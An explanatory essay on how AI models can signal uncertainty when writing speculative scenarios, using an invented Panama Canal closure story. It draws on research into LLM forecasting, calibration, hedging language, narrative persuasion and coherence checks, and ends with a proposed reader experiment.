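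The formula doesn't support that reading, because it simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure are swapped. A very optimistic model that gives success 95% and failure 5% scores zero. A positive score means the two answers add up to more than 100%, so the model tends to overrate whichever outcome it is asked about. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 13.1, gave success 57.3% and failure 55.8% on average. Cho and Koshiyama describe this model's answers as inflated on both sides.

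For scenarios, this is more troubling than optimism would be. A model with this habit will overestimate the probability of a closure when the user asks about a closure, and of an open canal when the user asks about that. The user can easily check for this by asking both questions and seeing whether the answers add up to 100%. Models also did well when the description included a statistic, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, and all of them simply gave that figure. A user who can find out how often big canals have closed in the past should therefore include that in the question.

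### Does it help to ask for several estimates?

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested whether models benefit from giving five weighted estimates in one reply, and found no consistent gain. For Tomasz, GPT-6.1 Sol's single estimate was 2%. When it gave five estimates, they ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

Asking for extra estimates sometimes made models less accurate. In one test, models were told what had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased the average error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 10.7 points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights raised the error on probability problems by 2.75 points, while using a weighted average instead of a plain one changed it by only about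 0.05 points.

Five estimates in one reply are not independent, because the model generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones. Estimates from separate conversations, or from different models, are more likely to contain different mistakes, but even different models can still give similar forecasts. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports that when four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, they picked the same most likely result in 92% of them.

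### How good are the best forecasts?

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions are about figures such as share prices and interest rates, while its market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. AI systems have been catching up quickly. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the best model was 0.017 Brier points behind superforecasters, about a year's progress, and projected that AI would draw level in November 2026.

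The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this had happened by July. The top system, from Cassi AI, scored about as well as the superforecasters overall and slightly better on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though the data leave more room for these to be somewhat behind.

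Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and no results appear to be out yet. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound, though limited. The best AI systems have matched superforecasters who worked alone and under time pressure in 2024, and a well-run team of superforecasters might do better.

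Market questions are also complicated by the fact that entrants can see the market's own price. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus calculates that by 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price they were given. A Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. At the World Cup, too, none of the four models achieved a better Brier score than the betting market. A forecaster that starts from a good price can score well with little judgment of its own, but someone asking about an obscure future event usually has no price to give it.

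Ordinary chatbots do less well than purpose-built systems. According to Metaculus results described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, off-the-shelf models were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users by May 2026 but were still far behind its professional forecasters. Models have improved since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. Claims about purpose-built systems also need checking. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that claims of parity with superforecasters had not yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or chance. One AI system scored 0.108 against a superforecaster median of 0.111, but on ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known.

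Older comparisons need to be read carefully. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* concluded that experts were far ahead of o3 by comparing the experts' median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.135. The experts' average was 0.157, worse than o3's, although they answered fewer questions. Their median was much lower than their average because most questions turned out as they expected, but a few bad misses greatly raised their average. On the second set of questions, the experts' average of 0.122 was slightly better than o3's 0.138.

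### Accurate but not calibrated

A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 0% for 50 events, none of which happen, and 100% for the other 50, of which 30 happen. The second forecaster is badly calibrated, since 20 of the "certain" events didn't happen, but scores slightly better, at 0.20, by separating likely events from unlikely ones.

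The evidence on models' calibration is older and less favourable than the evidence on their accuracy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, and mostly did worse than always predicting the average frequency. In the Metaculus experiment with scripts, models that answered directly were fairly well calibrated below 10%, but tended to be overconfident when they gave high probabilities. No published study appears to compare the calibration of the newest models with that of experts.

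### Questions without a track record

Most speculative questions differ from the ones in these tests. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and that the ones with known answers are mostly short-term and about regular statistics. Some of its questions run for up to ten years, but few of those have been settled. The canal question runs for three years. There is little evidence about how well models forecast that far ahead, particularly for events with few precedents and little data.

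Low probabilities are hard to test, even on short-term questions. If an event has a 3% chance, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected Brier score only 0.0004 worse than one who says 3%. ForecastBench can't detect a difference that small, but a shipping company deciding whether to reserve another route would face three times the risk it was told. Even counting the outcomes of 100 events may not reveal the error. If the events are independent and each has a 3% chance, there is about a one-in-five chance that at most one happens, which would make the 1% forecast look right.

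Some forecasts can never be scored. If a user asks how closing the canal in 2029 would affect world trade, and the canal stays open, nobody will find out whether the model's answer was right. According to Good Judgment, no benchmark tests whether a model can choose the right question. In its trials, models wrongly assumed that data existed and wrote questions whose outcomes would have been ambiguous. No forecasting record appears to include both the probability of a scenario's complete chain of events and the probability of its outcome by any route. Researchers can check whether such probabilities are consistent before the outcome is known, but consistent probabilities can all be wrong.

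## How should a model signal uncertainty inside a speculative scenario?

A model that puts the chance of a canal closure at 3.5% still has to get that figure across to someone absorbed in a story about street protests and a shrinking lake. Researchers have tested most of the ways it might do this, but usually one at a time and on questions with known answers, so applying their results to scenarios takes some guesswork.

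### A disclaimer

The simplest signal is a general disclaimer, such as ChatGPT's reminder to check important facts. This disclaimer is independent of the model's answers, according to an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The same words therefore accompany a story about the canal and an explanation of photosynthesis, so they can't help a reader decide which to doubt.

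A model can label the story itself, as Citrini Research did when it called its memo a scenario and not a prediction. Most readers already know that a story set in 2029 isn't fact. The label doesn't tell them whether the outcome has a 0.5% chance or a 30% chance, because "scenario" could describe either.

Stories seem to influence people even when they know the story is invented. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, explaining an event made it seem more likely even to students who knew it was hypothetical. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed the students were, the closer their beliefs were to the story, and it made no detectable difference whether the researchers had presented it as fact or as fiction.

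### "I'm not sure"

Unlike a fixed disclaimer, a verbal hedge can vary from one answer to the next. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a model's prose how confident it is. Each of the 301 American participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

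The researchers measured the models' confidence by the probabilities they gave to possible answers or, for short answers, to the statement that the answer was true. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the models had more confidence in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

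In a second experiment, the models expressed low, medium or high confidence and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-4o's responses were typically 95, 24 and 9 words long, respectively. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. People told right answers from wrong ones 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scenarios are often several hundred words long, so they may also raise people's confidence without improving their judgment.

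Steyvers and colleagues found that people had much less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am somewhat sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence, the researchers kept only the judgments where the two happened to match. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a model that hedged this way throughout, so this result comes from a simulation.

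Matched wording didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and mostly lacked the knowledge to correct it, so spotting a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. This limitation matters less for scenarios, because a reader who realises that a closure is improbable doesn't need to work out what will happen instead.

The form of the hedge matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. A narrator describing Panama in 2029 can't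 easily say "I'm not sure", so a first-person hedge probably belongs before the story rather than inside it.

Hedges inside the story also give readers little sense of how likely the events are. A model could write that the rains might fail, the city might ration water and the government might give in. Each "might" is accurate, but the word fits an 80% step as well as a 5% one, and repeating it doesn't show how quickly the probability of the whole chain falls as steps are added.

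### What does "unlikely" mean?

People disagree about what words for probability mean. Sherman Kent studied the problem at the CIA, where analysts needed to know what their readers understood by words such as "probable". *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that models attached to 17 such expressions with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 differed from people on 12 of them. The medians differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance", but were the same for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

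GPT-4's figure for "we doubt" also changed by 40 points when the researchers prompted it in Chinese instead of English. In another test, they gave it past measurements and asked it to choose a phrase for how likely the next one was to fall within a certain range. It did much better than chance but was far from consistent. These models are old, and newer ones may match people better, but no model can match everyone because readers differ from one another.

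The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to make its probability terms precise by defining them numerically, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, found that people took such phrases to mean something much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase helped. Even if readers understood the definition perfectly, "very unlikely" would describe both a 3.5% chance that the canal closes and a 0.5% chance that it closes the way the story describes.

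Readers may also learn to skip hedges. If a model writes "I'm not sure" before every answer, the phrase is as common before right answers as before wrong ones, so readers are right to ignore it. The hedges in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues helped people because they varied with the model's confidence. Readers will therefore notice a model's uncertainty about the canal only if the model leaves out the hedge when it explains how a lock works.

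### A number before the story

A percentage avoids most of these differences in interpretation. There are two reasons to put it before the story. First, writing the story could affect the model's estimate. Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that a model that has committed to an answer then writes an explanation to fit it, and so sounds too sure. An estimate made after eight paragraphs about a drought could be distorted in the same way. Second, a reader who sees 3.5% first may use it as an anchor. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order matters with scenarios.

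Readers may still pay more attention to the story than to the number. *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decision Makers Varying in Numeracy* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) studied this by giving people forecasts, for example of a terrorist attack, that stated how likely the event was. When the forecast contained only the number, people used it whether or not they were good with numbers. When it also contained narrative evidence, those who were less good with numbers relied more on the narrative. Stating a percentage therefore probably helps these readers least, even though they are the most likely to be misled by a story.

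Counts may help more. A model could write that the canal closes in about 35 of 1,000 possible futures, and in the way the story describes in 5 of those 35. This makes it obvious that the story covers only some of the futures in which the canal closes. The same kind of comparison reduced errors most in the experiments on heart attacks.

Vague language about probability loses information that numbers would keep. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the broad categories analysts usually express in words made them less accurate, particularly those of the best forecasters. The usual objection to numbers is false precision, since nobody can distinguish a 3.5% chance of a closure from a 3% chance, and models have little record of forecasting rare events three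 years ahead.

That result supports using numbers from forecasters with a good record, but a chatbot may not have such a record for this kind of question. A reasonable compromise is to round the number, give a range and explain where the estimate comes from. "About 3 or 4%, though 1% or 8% wouldn't surprise me" expresses the doubt and still rules out 30%. If the model has found how often large canals have closed, it should include that figure, because the reader can check it.

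### Numbers for each step

A model could also give a probability for every step. The table shows invented probabilities for each step in a shorter version of the canal story, which agree with the 0.5% for the whole story.

| Step | Chance once the earlier steps have happened | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| Panama has a severe two-year drought before the end of 2029 | 10% | 10% |
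| The canal authority halves the number of daily crossings | 50% | 5% |
| The government promises households first claim on the lake | 25% | 1.25% |
| The authority suspends crossings by large ships for at least a month | 40% | 0.5% |

The numbers let readers find the step they disagree with. Someone who knows Panamanian politics might think the government's promise is far more likely than 25%, and can change that figure without discarding the others. The last column also shows that the story becomes less probable as it gets more detailed, even though the added detail may make it feel more convincing.

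However, errors in the probabilities also multiply. If all four figures are too low by a factor of 1.5, the true chance of the whole story is about 2.5%, and if all four are too high by the same factor, it is about 0.1%. A long list of steps also encourages the multiple-stage fallacy, so some readers will mistake 0.5%, the estimate for the whole story, for the chance of a closure. Others will remember the 40% in the last row and forget that it applies only after a drought, halved traffic and a political promise.

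Whenever a model gives the probability of the story, it should therefore also give the probability of the outcome. It can usually leave out the figures for most steps and name the one or two steps that matter most, then give the full table to anyone who asks for it or has a decision to make.

### Which details are real?

The canal story mixes facts with invented events. The locks do use fresh water from Gatun Lake, but the promise to give households first claim on it is invented. Readers who can't tell which is which may believe the promise, or dismiss the fact about the lake along with the rest of the story.

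Readers are bad at separating fact from invention in a story without help. In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio gave students short stories that contained false statements about the world, then tested their general knowledge. The students repeated errors from the stories, even when warned beforehand that the stories contained some. They repeated fewer when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error while reading. The experiment tested knowledge rather than probability, but it suggests that a reminder attached to a particular detail works better than a general warning at the top of a scenario.

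Marking only some of a scenario's invented details can make readers believe the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without a warning. Similarly, if a model writes a scenario about Panama and marks the protests as invented but not the water rationing, readers may conclude that Panama has announced rationing. It is safer to list the few real details and say that everything else is invented.

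The model should include the strongest fact against the story so that the list isn't one-sided. For the canal, that fact is probably that it stayed open during the drought that began in 2023.

### A second story with a different ending

Another way to counter a persuasive story is to offer a competing one. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on 192 people. Each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability that their answer was right, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then gave a new probability. The model's first guess was right on three of the four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Before the conversation, half of the participants read a model-written argument for each of the two possible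 answers.

People who read both arguments moved towards the model's guess by 1.07 in log odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% instead of 83%. Accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, which is not a clear difference, and neither group beat the model's 75%. Brier scores were about 14% worse for those who read both arguments. In an unplanned analysis, they were more accurate than the others when the model's guess was wrong.

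This pattern makes sense if the arguments mostly made people more hesitant. The model was right three times out of four, so hesitation hurt more often than it helped. But the outcome described in a scenario about an improbable event usually doesn't happen. Suppose a reader starts at a correct 3.5% and a scenario has the same effect as the model's guess. A shift of 1.60 would take the reader to about 15%, and a shift of 1.07 to about 10%, which is better but still nearly three times too high.

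Earlier research suggests that a rival scenario should be plausible. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked people to explain either one possible outcome of an event or two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias that came from explaining the first, even when the second wasn't its opposite, but not when the second was implausible. A rival story in which heavy rain suddenly refills Gatun Lake would therefore do little to reduce the bias. A better one would keep the drought and have the authority admit fewer ships.

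A model probably needs to give only one or two alternatives to its scenario. Jing, Madore and Schacter, in *Preparing for What Might Happen*, describe two studies by Bentz and colleagues on imagined bad events. In the first, thinking of three better outcomes made the events seem less plausible. In the second, thinking of five worked no better than thinking of two, perhaps because the later ones were harder to come up with and less realistic.

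In Jing and colleagues' first experiment, 26 students imagined misfortunes such as a bad exam grade, then had five minutes to write down as many better versions of each as they could. They wrote more versions after they had practised recalling the details of a short video than after they had talked about it in general terms. Their ratings of how plausible the original misfortune was also fell further after the recall practice. But a better version could keep the bad grade and just say that the exam hardly counted. The practice might also have affected the ratings in some other way. Like the participants in the Bentz studies, these students came up with the alternatives themselves, while a chatbot user would only read them.

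Adding a rival story also carries a risk, because readers may think two stories of equal length are equally likely. Palta and colleagues found that people became less sure of correct answers after reading arguments on both sides. In the canal example, the canal is far more likely to stay open, so the model has to state a probability for each ending.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

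Developers' own rules allow all these signals. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduces a version built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. That value includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and that OpenAI admits its models don't fully follow the Spec yet.

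A request to explain how the canal might close falls between these two cases, because the user has asked for one side of the story but may well want an objective answer about the odds. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that the model should consider how users might respond to information or consequences they have overlooked, but should not treat its guess about their decision as the decision itself. By that standard, the model should mention that a closure is improbable and then write the story anyway. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases, and a half-fictional forecast is a fairly hard case.

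Two examples in the October 2025 version come close to the signals described here. In one, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and the model offers to set out the case for and against. In the other, a user feels dizzy on standing up. The good answer notes that there are many possible causes before describing the typical one, while the bad answer just names a condition. OpenAI's examples are about investment and medicine, but a canal closure also has many possible causes, and a scenario describes only one of them.

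In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it brainstorms, argues a side on request or plays a role that the user has set up. But the constitution also rules out using true statements or selective framing to create a false impression.

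Under these rules, Claude may invent a protest in Panama City because the user asked for a story. Any probability Claude gives is a sincere assertion, so it should be Claude's honest estimate. Choosing which true facts to include in the story is harder. Fiction can normally mention the 2023 drought without mentioning that the canal stayed open, but the omission could mislead someone trying to judge the risk.

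### The canal answer, rewritten

Here is a short, invented answer to the user's question about how the canal might close, without any signals of uncertainty.

> The rains fail in 2027, and Gatun Lake enters the dry season at a record low. By March 2028 the canal authority has halved the number of daily crossings. A second dry year follows. Panama City starts rationing water in January 2029, protesters fill the streets, and the government promises households first claim on the lake. In May the authority suspends crossings by large ships for six weeks.

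The version below keeps every word of the story and adds most of the signals.

> The canal will probably stay open. I'd put the chance that it closes to large ships for a month or more before the end of 2029, for any reason, at 3 or 4%, though 1% or 8% wouldn't surprise me. Out of 1,000 possible futures, I'd expect a closure in about 35, and about 5 of those would roughly follow this unlikely scenario. The rains fail in 2027, and Gatun Lake enters the dry season at a record low. By March 2028 the canal authority has halved the number of daily crossings. A second dry year follows. Panama City starts rationing water in January 2029, protesters fill the streets, and the government promises households first claim on the lake. In May the authority suspends crossings by large ships for six weeks. The real parts of this scenario are that the lake fills the canal's locks and supplies the city's drinking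 water, and that the authority has cut crossings before, during the drought that began in 2023. The canal stayed open that time. I made up everything else. I'd put the chance of a severe two-year drought at only about 10%. If one comes, I most doubt that the government would make that promise. Even with traffic halved, I'd give it one chance in four. It's more likely that the authority admits fewer ships, makes them carry less and keeps the canal open until the rains return. I'd expect the canal to stay open in about 85 of 100 droughts this bad.

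The first paragraph uses first-person language because Kim and colleagues found that it had the clearest effect. The estimate comes before the story, and the counts show that the story is only one of several ways the canal could close. The rival ending is short but includes a number, so readers don't have to judge its likelihood by its length.

The rewritten answer is more than three times as long as the original, which could be a problem because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident. Their long explanations mostly supported the model's answer, whereas the added text here mostly gives reasons to doubt the story, so the effect may differ. Nobody appears to have tested this combination of signals. If readers will accept only one addition, the estimate in the first paragraph is probably the one to keep, since only it directly answers how likely a closure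 is.

### Spoiled stories and real dangers

A novelist who asks for a thriller chapter about the canal's closure doesn't want percentages or a paragraph on its probability, because they would spoil the story. The model can usually tell this from the request. The rewritten answer keeps all the signals of uncertainty outside the story, so even someone reading for pleasure isn't interrupted.

If the statements of uncertainty are outside the story, a user can copy the story and post it without them. People who see it later won't know that the model gave the event a 5 in 1,000 chance. The title includes the word "unlikely" to give those readers some warning if it is copied with the text. For a story that looks like a news report, a model might reasonably require a visible label, even though labels do little to change how likely an event seems.

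A more serious objection is that these signals could make people ignore real dangers. Someone who reads that a closure is improbable may not consider it further, although even a small chance can matter a great deal. The shipping company in the earlier example should reserve another route if the chance of a closure is above 4%. The model's best estimate is 3.5%, but its range is 1% to 8%, so the company has good reason to investigate further. For outcomes that threaten lives, even a much smaller chance could justify precautions. When the stakes are high, the model should describe them next to the probability so that readers don't assume they can ignore an unlikely outcome.

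A model should also signal when an outcome is likely. If a user asks how a recession could begin somewhere in Europe within ten years, the model should write that a recession is very likely but this particular version of it is not, and identify which parts of the story the user can check today. A model that had learned to call every scenario far-fetched would mislead this user as badly as a gripping story misleads someone about the canal.

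## How could one measure whether a scenario leaves readers well calibrated?

To learn whether the rewritten canal answer would leave readers with a better estimate than the original, researchers have to measure readers' estimates separately from the model's forecasts. Readers could come away with the wrong number even if the model's stated probabilities match how often events happen and cohere, meaning that together they obey the rules of probability.

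### Good forecasts, misled readers

Suppose a model writes scenarios about 200 unlikely events and gives each event a 5% chance. Ten of them happen, so the model is well calibrated. In separate conversations it gives each event a 95% chance of not happening and each full story a 1% chance, so its probabilities are also consistent. But it mentions the 5% at the end of a gripping page, and the average reader leaves with an estimate of 16%, which amounts to expecting 32 of the events to happen instead of ten.

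A milder version of this has happened in practice. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people raised the probability they gave a model's first guess from 53% to about 81% after questioning the model. The guess was right on three of the four questions, or 75%. Four questions are too few to measure calibration well, but Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated how often models were right.

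### Do the model's probabilities cohere?

Researchers can test coherence without waiting until 2029. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Each check compares a model's answers to several logically related questions, asked in separate queries, with a rule of probability. The table shows four of the checks. Its probabilities for the canal are invented, and they pass all four.

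| Check | Rule | Canal example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | The canal closes (3.5%) or stays open (96.5%) |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | The whole story (0.5%) is no likelier than a closure (3.5%) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Severe drought (10%) × closure given drought (15%) = both (1.5%) |
| Expected evidence | P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A) | 15% × 10% + 2.2% × 90% = 3.5% |

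Models rarely pass exactly, so Paleka and colleagues measure how far off they are. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the probabilities are incoherent, someone can place bets that make money whatever happens, and the guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. When a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the profit is −2 ln(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)), which is zero if p and q add up to 1.

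Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers set as the limit for passing. If a model assigned 5% to the canal closing and 85% to it staying open, the total would also be ten points away from 100%, but the profit would be about 0.03. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, which suits scenarios about unlikely events.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question sets. It failed the consequence check on 18% of the sets based on news articles and 27% of those based on forecasting sites.

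Coherence is some guide to accuracy. Across the forecasters in the study, violations of the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on one collection of questions and 0.71 on another. The negation check is not much help, since its correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate. A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the negation and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

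Newer models still give incoherent answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return would fall in various ranges. They too measure incoherence as a guaranteed profit. A score of 0.002 means the answers would become coherent if each probability moved by at most 0.2 percentage points. Incoherence scores ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

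Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", made gpt-oss-120b less coherent, sometimes by a factor of about ten. A user who has spent an hour imagining a closure has added far more than one remark to the conversation. Asking about all 14 ranges in a single query almost eliminated the incoherence. That may be why most models did very well on two similar checks in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared the probabilities a model gave to different outcomes of the same event.

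These checks don't require known outcomes, so they work for distant futures. Andrews and Sarkar applied theirs to trading days two, five and ten years away, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. But coherence is a weak requirement. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

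Removing inconsistencies from forecasts doesn't necessarily make them more accurate either. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions. A language model with no special training for the task removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. A small model they trained to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning, the small model improved the score by only 2.7%.

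### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its texts enable readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions. After reading a text, readers give a probability to each possible answer to a question. Their forecasts are calibrated if 30% of the answers they give a probability of 30% turn out to be right, and likewise for every other probability.

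Good calibration has to be defined for a particular kind of reader, because the same canal scenario could leave an engineer well calibrated but mislead someone who has never heard of Gatun Lake.

Band and colleagues had a small model, Llama 2 7B, write eight paragraphs on the same topic. They used another model, Claude 2, to merge these into one paragraph that stated a level of confidence in each claim. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island* as the answer to a question about a book, the merged paragraph might give that answer a 75% chance. The researchers then trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly.

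The second step was reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a program standing in for a reader listed the possible answers to a related question and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. Like the Brier score, this rule gives the best average score when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so the model does best by writing text that leads its reader to those probabilities.

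The researchers then tested the result on people, using 1,008 trivia questions. They grouped forecasts with similar confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps to get the calibration error.

| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| For factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First step only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
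| Both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement came from the first step, which taught the model to state its confidence at all. The instructions to readers also favoured this method, because Band and colleagues told people to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew. Paragraphs with no statement of confidence therefore counted as completely certain, so the 0.404 in the first row is the share of answers that were wrong.

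The human readers were also a select group. Of 117 crowdworkers, 15 qualified, and the researchers later dropped five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. The experiment shows that careful people can recover probabilities from a text that states them, but not what an absorbed reader of a story would believe. Telling readers to interpret the text literally might even remove the effect that a test of scenarios needs to measure.

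Related methods mostly score the model's own words or the reactions of a simulated audience. In *LACIE* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained models by having a simulated listener accept or reject their answers. The models became better at sounding confident only when they were right, and they declined to answer more often. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives a model one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of its stated confidence. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. This reward doesn't measure how readers interpret the stated confidence.

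*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the confidence wording in a text after a model has written it, but leaves adapting that wording to particular audiences for future work. None of these methods appears to involve asking people, after they read a scenario, what they expect to happen.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment below is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It builds on the earlier comparison of no text, a plain list and a vivid scenario. Researchers would randomly assign people to the three groups, and the first group would read an unrelated article. Other people would check beforehand that the list and the scenario contained the same information.

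Each participant would estimate the probability of a closure only once, because an estimate made before reading could anchor a later one. A panel of experienced forecasters who had studied the facts but not seen the scenario would provide a reference probability. Suppose this is 5%, a rounder figure than the 3.5% used earlier.

| Group | Average estimate | Distance from the reference in log odds | Expected Brier score |
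|---|---|---|---|
| No text about the canal | 3% | −0.53 | 0.0479 |
| Plain list | 8% | +0.50 | 0.0484 |
| Vivid scenario | 16% | +1.29 | 0.0596 |

The vividness effect is the difference between belief after reading the scenario (16%) and after reading the list (8%), which is 0.78 in log odds. The scenario shifts belief by 1.82 in total, from 3% to 16%. The facts justify 0.53 of that shift (from 3% to 5%), readers' overreaction to the facts adds 0.50 (from 5% to 8%), and the storytelling adds the other 0.78. Without the list, researchers would attribute the whole shift to the storytelling.

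The scenario worsens the expected Brier score from 0.048 to 0.060, where the best possible expected score is 0.0475. These figures assume that everyone in a group gives the group's average estimate. If half of the scenario's readers said 6% and half said 26%, the average would still be 16%, but the expected score would be 0.070. Researchers should therefore score each reader and then average the scores.

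If the canal did close, the result would also be misleading. The scenario's readers would score 0.71, better than the 0.85 of the list's readers, so the story would seem to have helped. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the scenario's readers would score better only if more than 12 of the events happened, and the chance of that is less than 1%. The researchers would need 100 different scenarios anyway, because they can't learn what stories do in general from one story about Panama.

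The experiment needn't be large. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds, about 80 readers per group would give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.78. Detecting an effect a quarter as large would take about 1,200 per group. Since an answer of 0% has no finite log odds, the researchers should decide in advance to count it as, say, 0.1%. They could also ask the same readers again a month later, when some may have forgotten where the story came from.

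### Details, signals and conversations

Testing more groups could show what causes the effect. To test whether the number of details matters, some people would read scenarios with two, four or eight events, and others would read matching lists. If the additional events contained no new information about the canal's risks, they shouldn't change people's estimates of the chance of a closure. If estimates rose with the number of events in the scenarios but not in the lists, that would suggest that detailed storytelling misleads people.

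Each signal of uncertainty, from a simple label to a rival ending, also needs its own group of readers. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) used a similar comparison. People answered ten yes-or-no questions, then revised their answers after seeing a model's answer, either alone or with the model's stated confidence.

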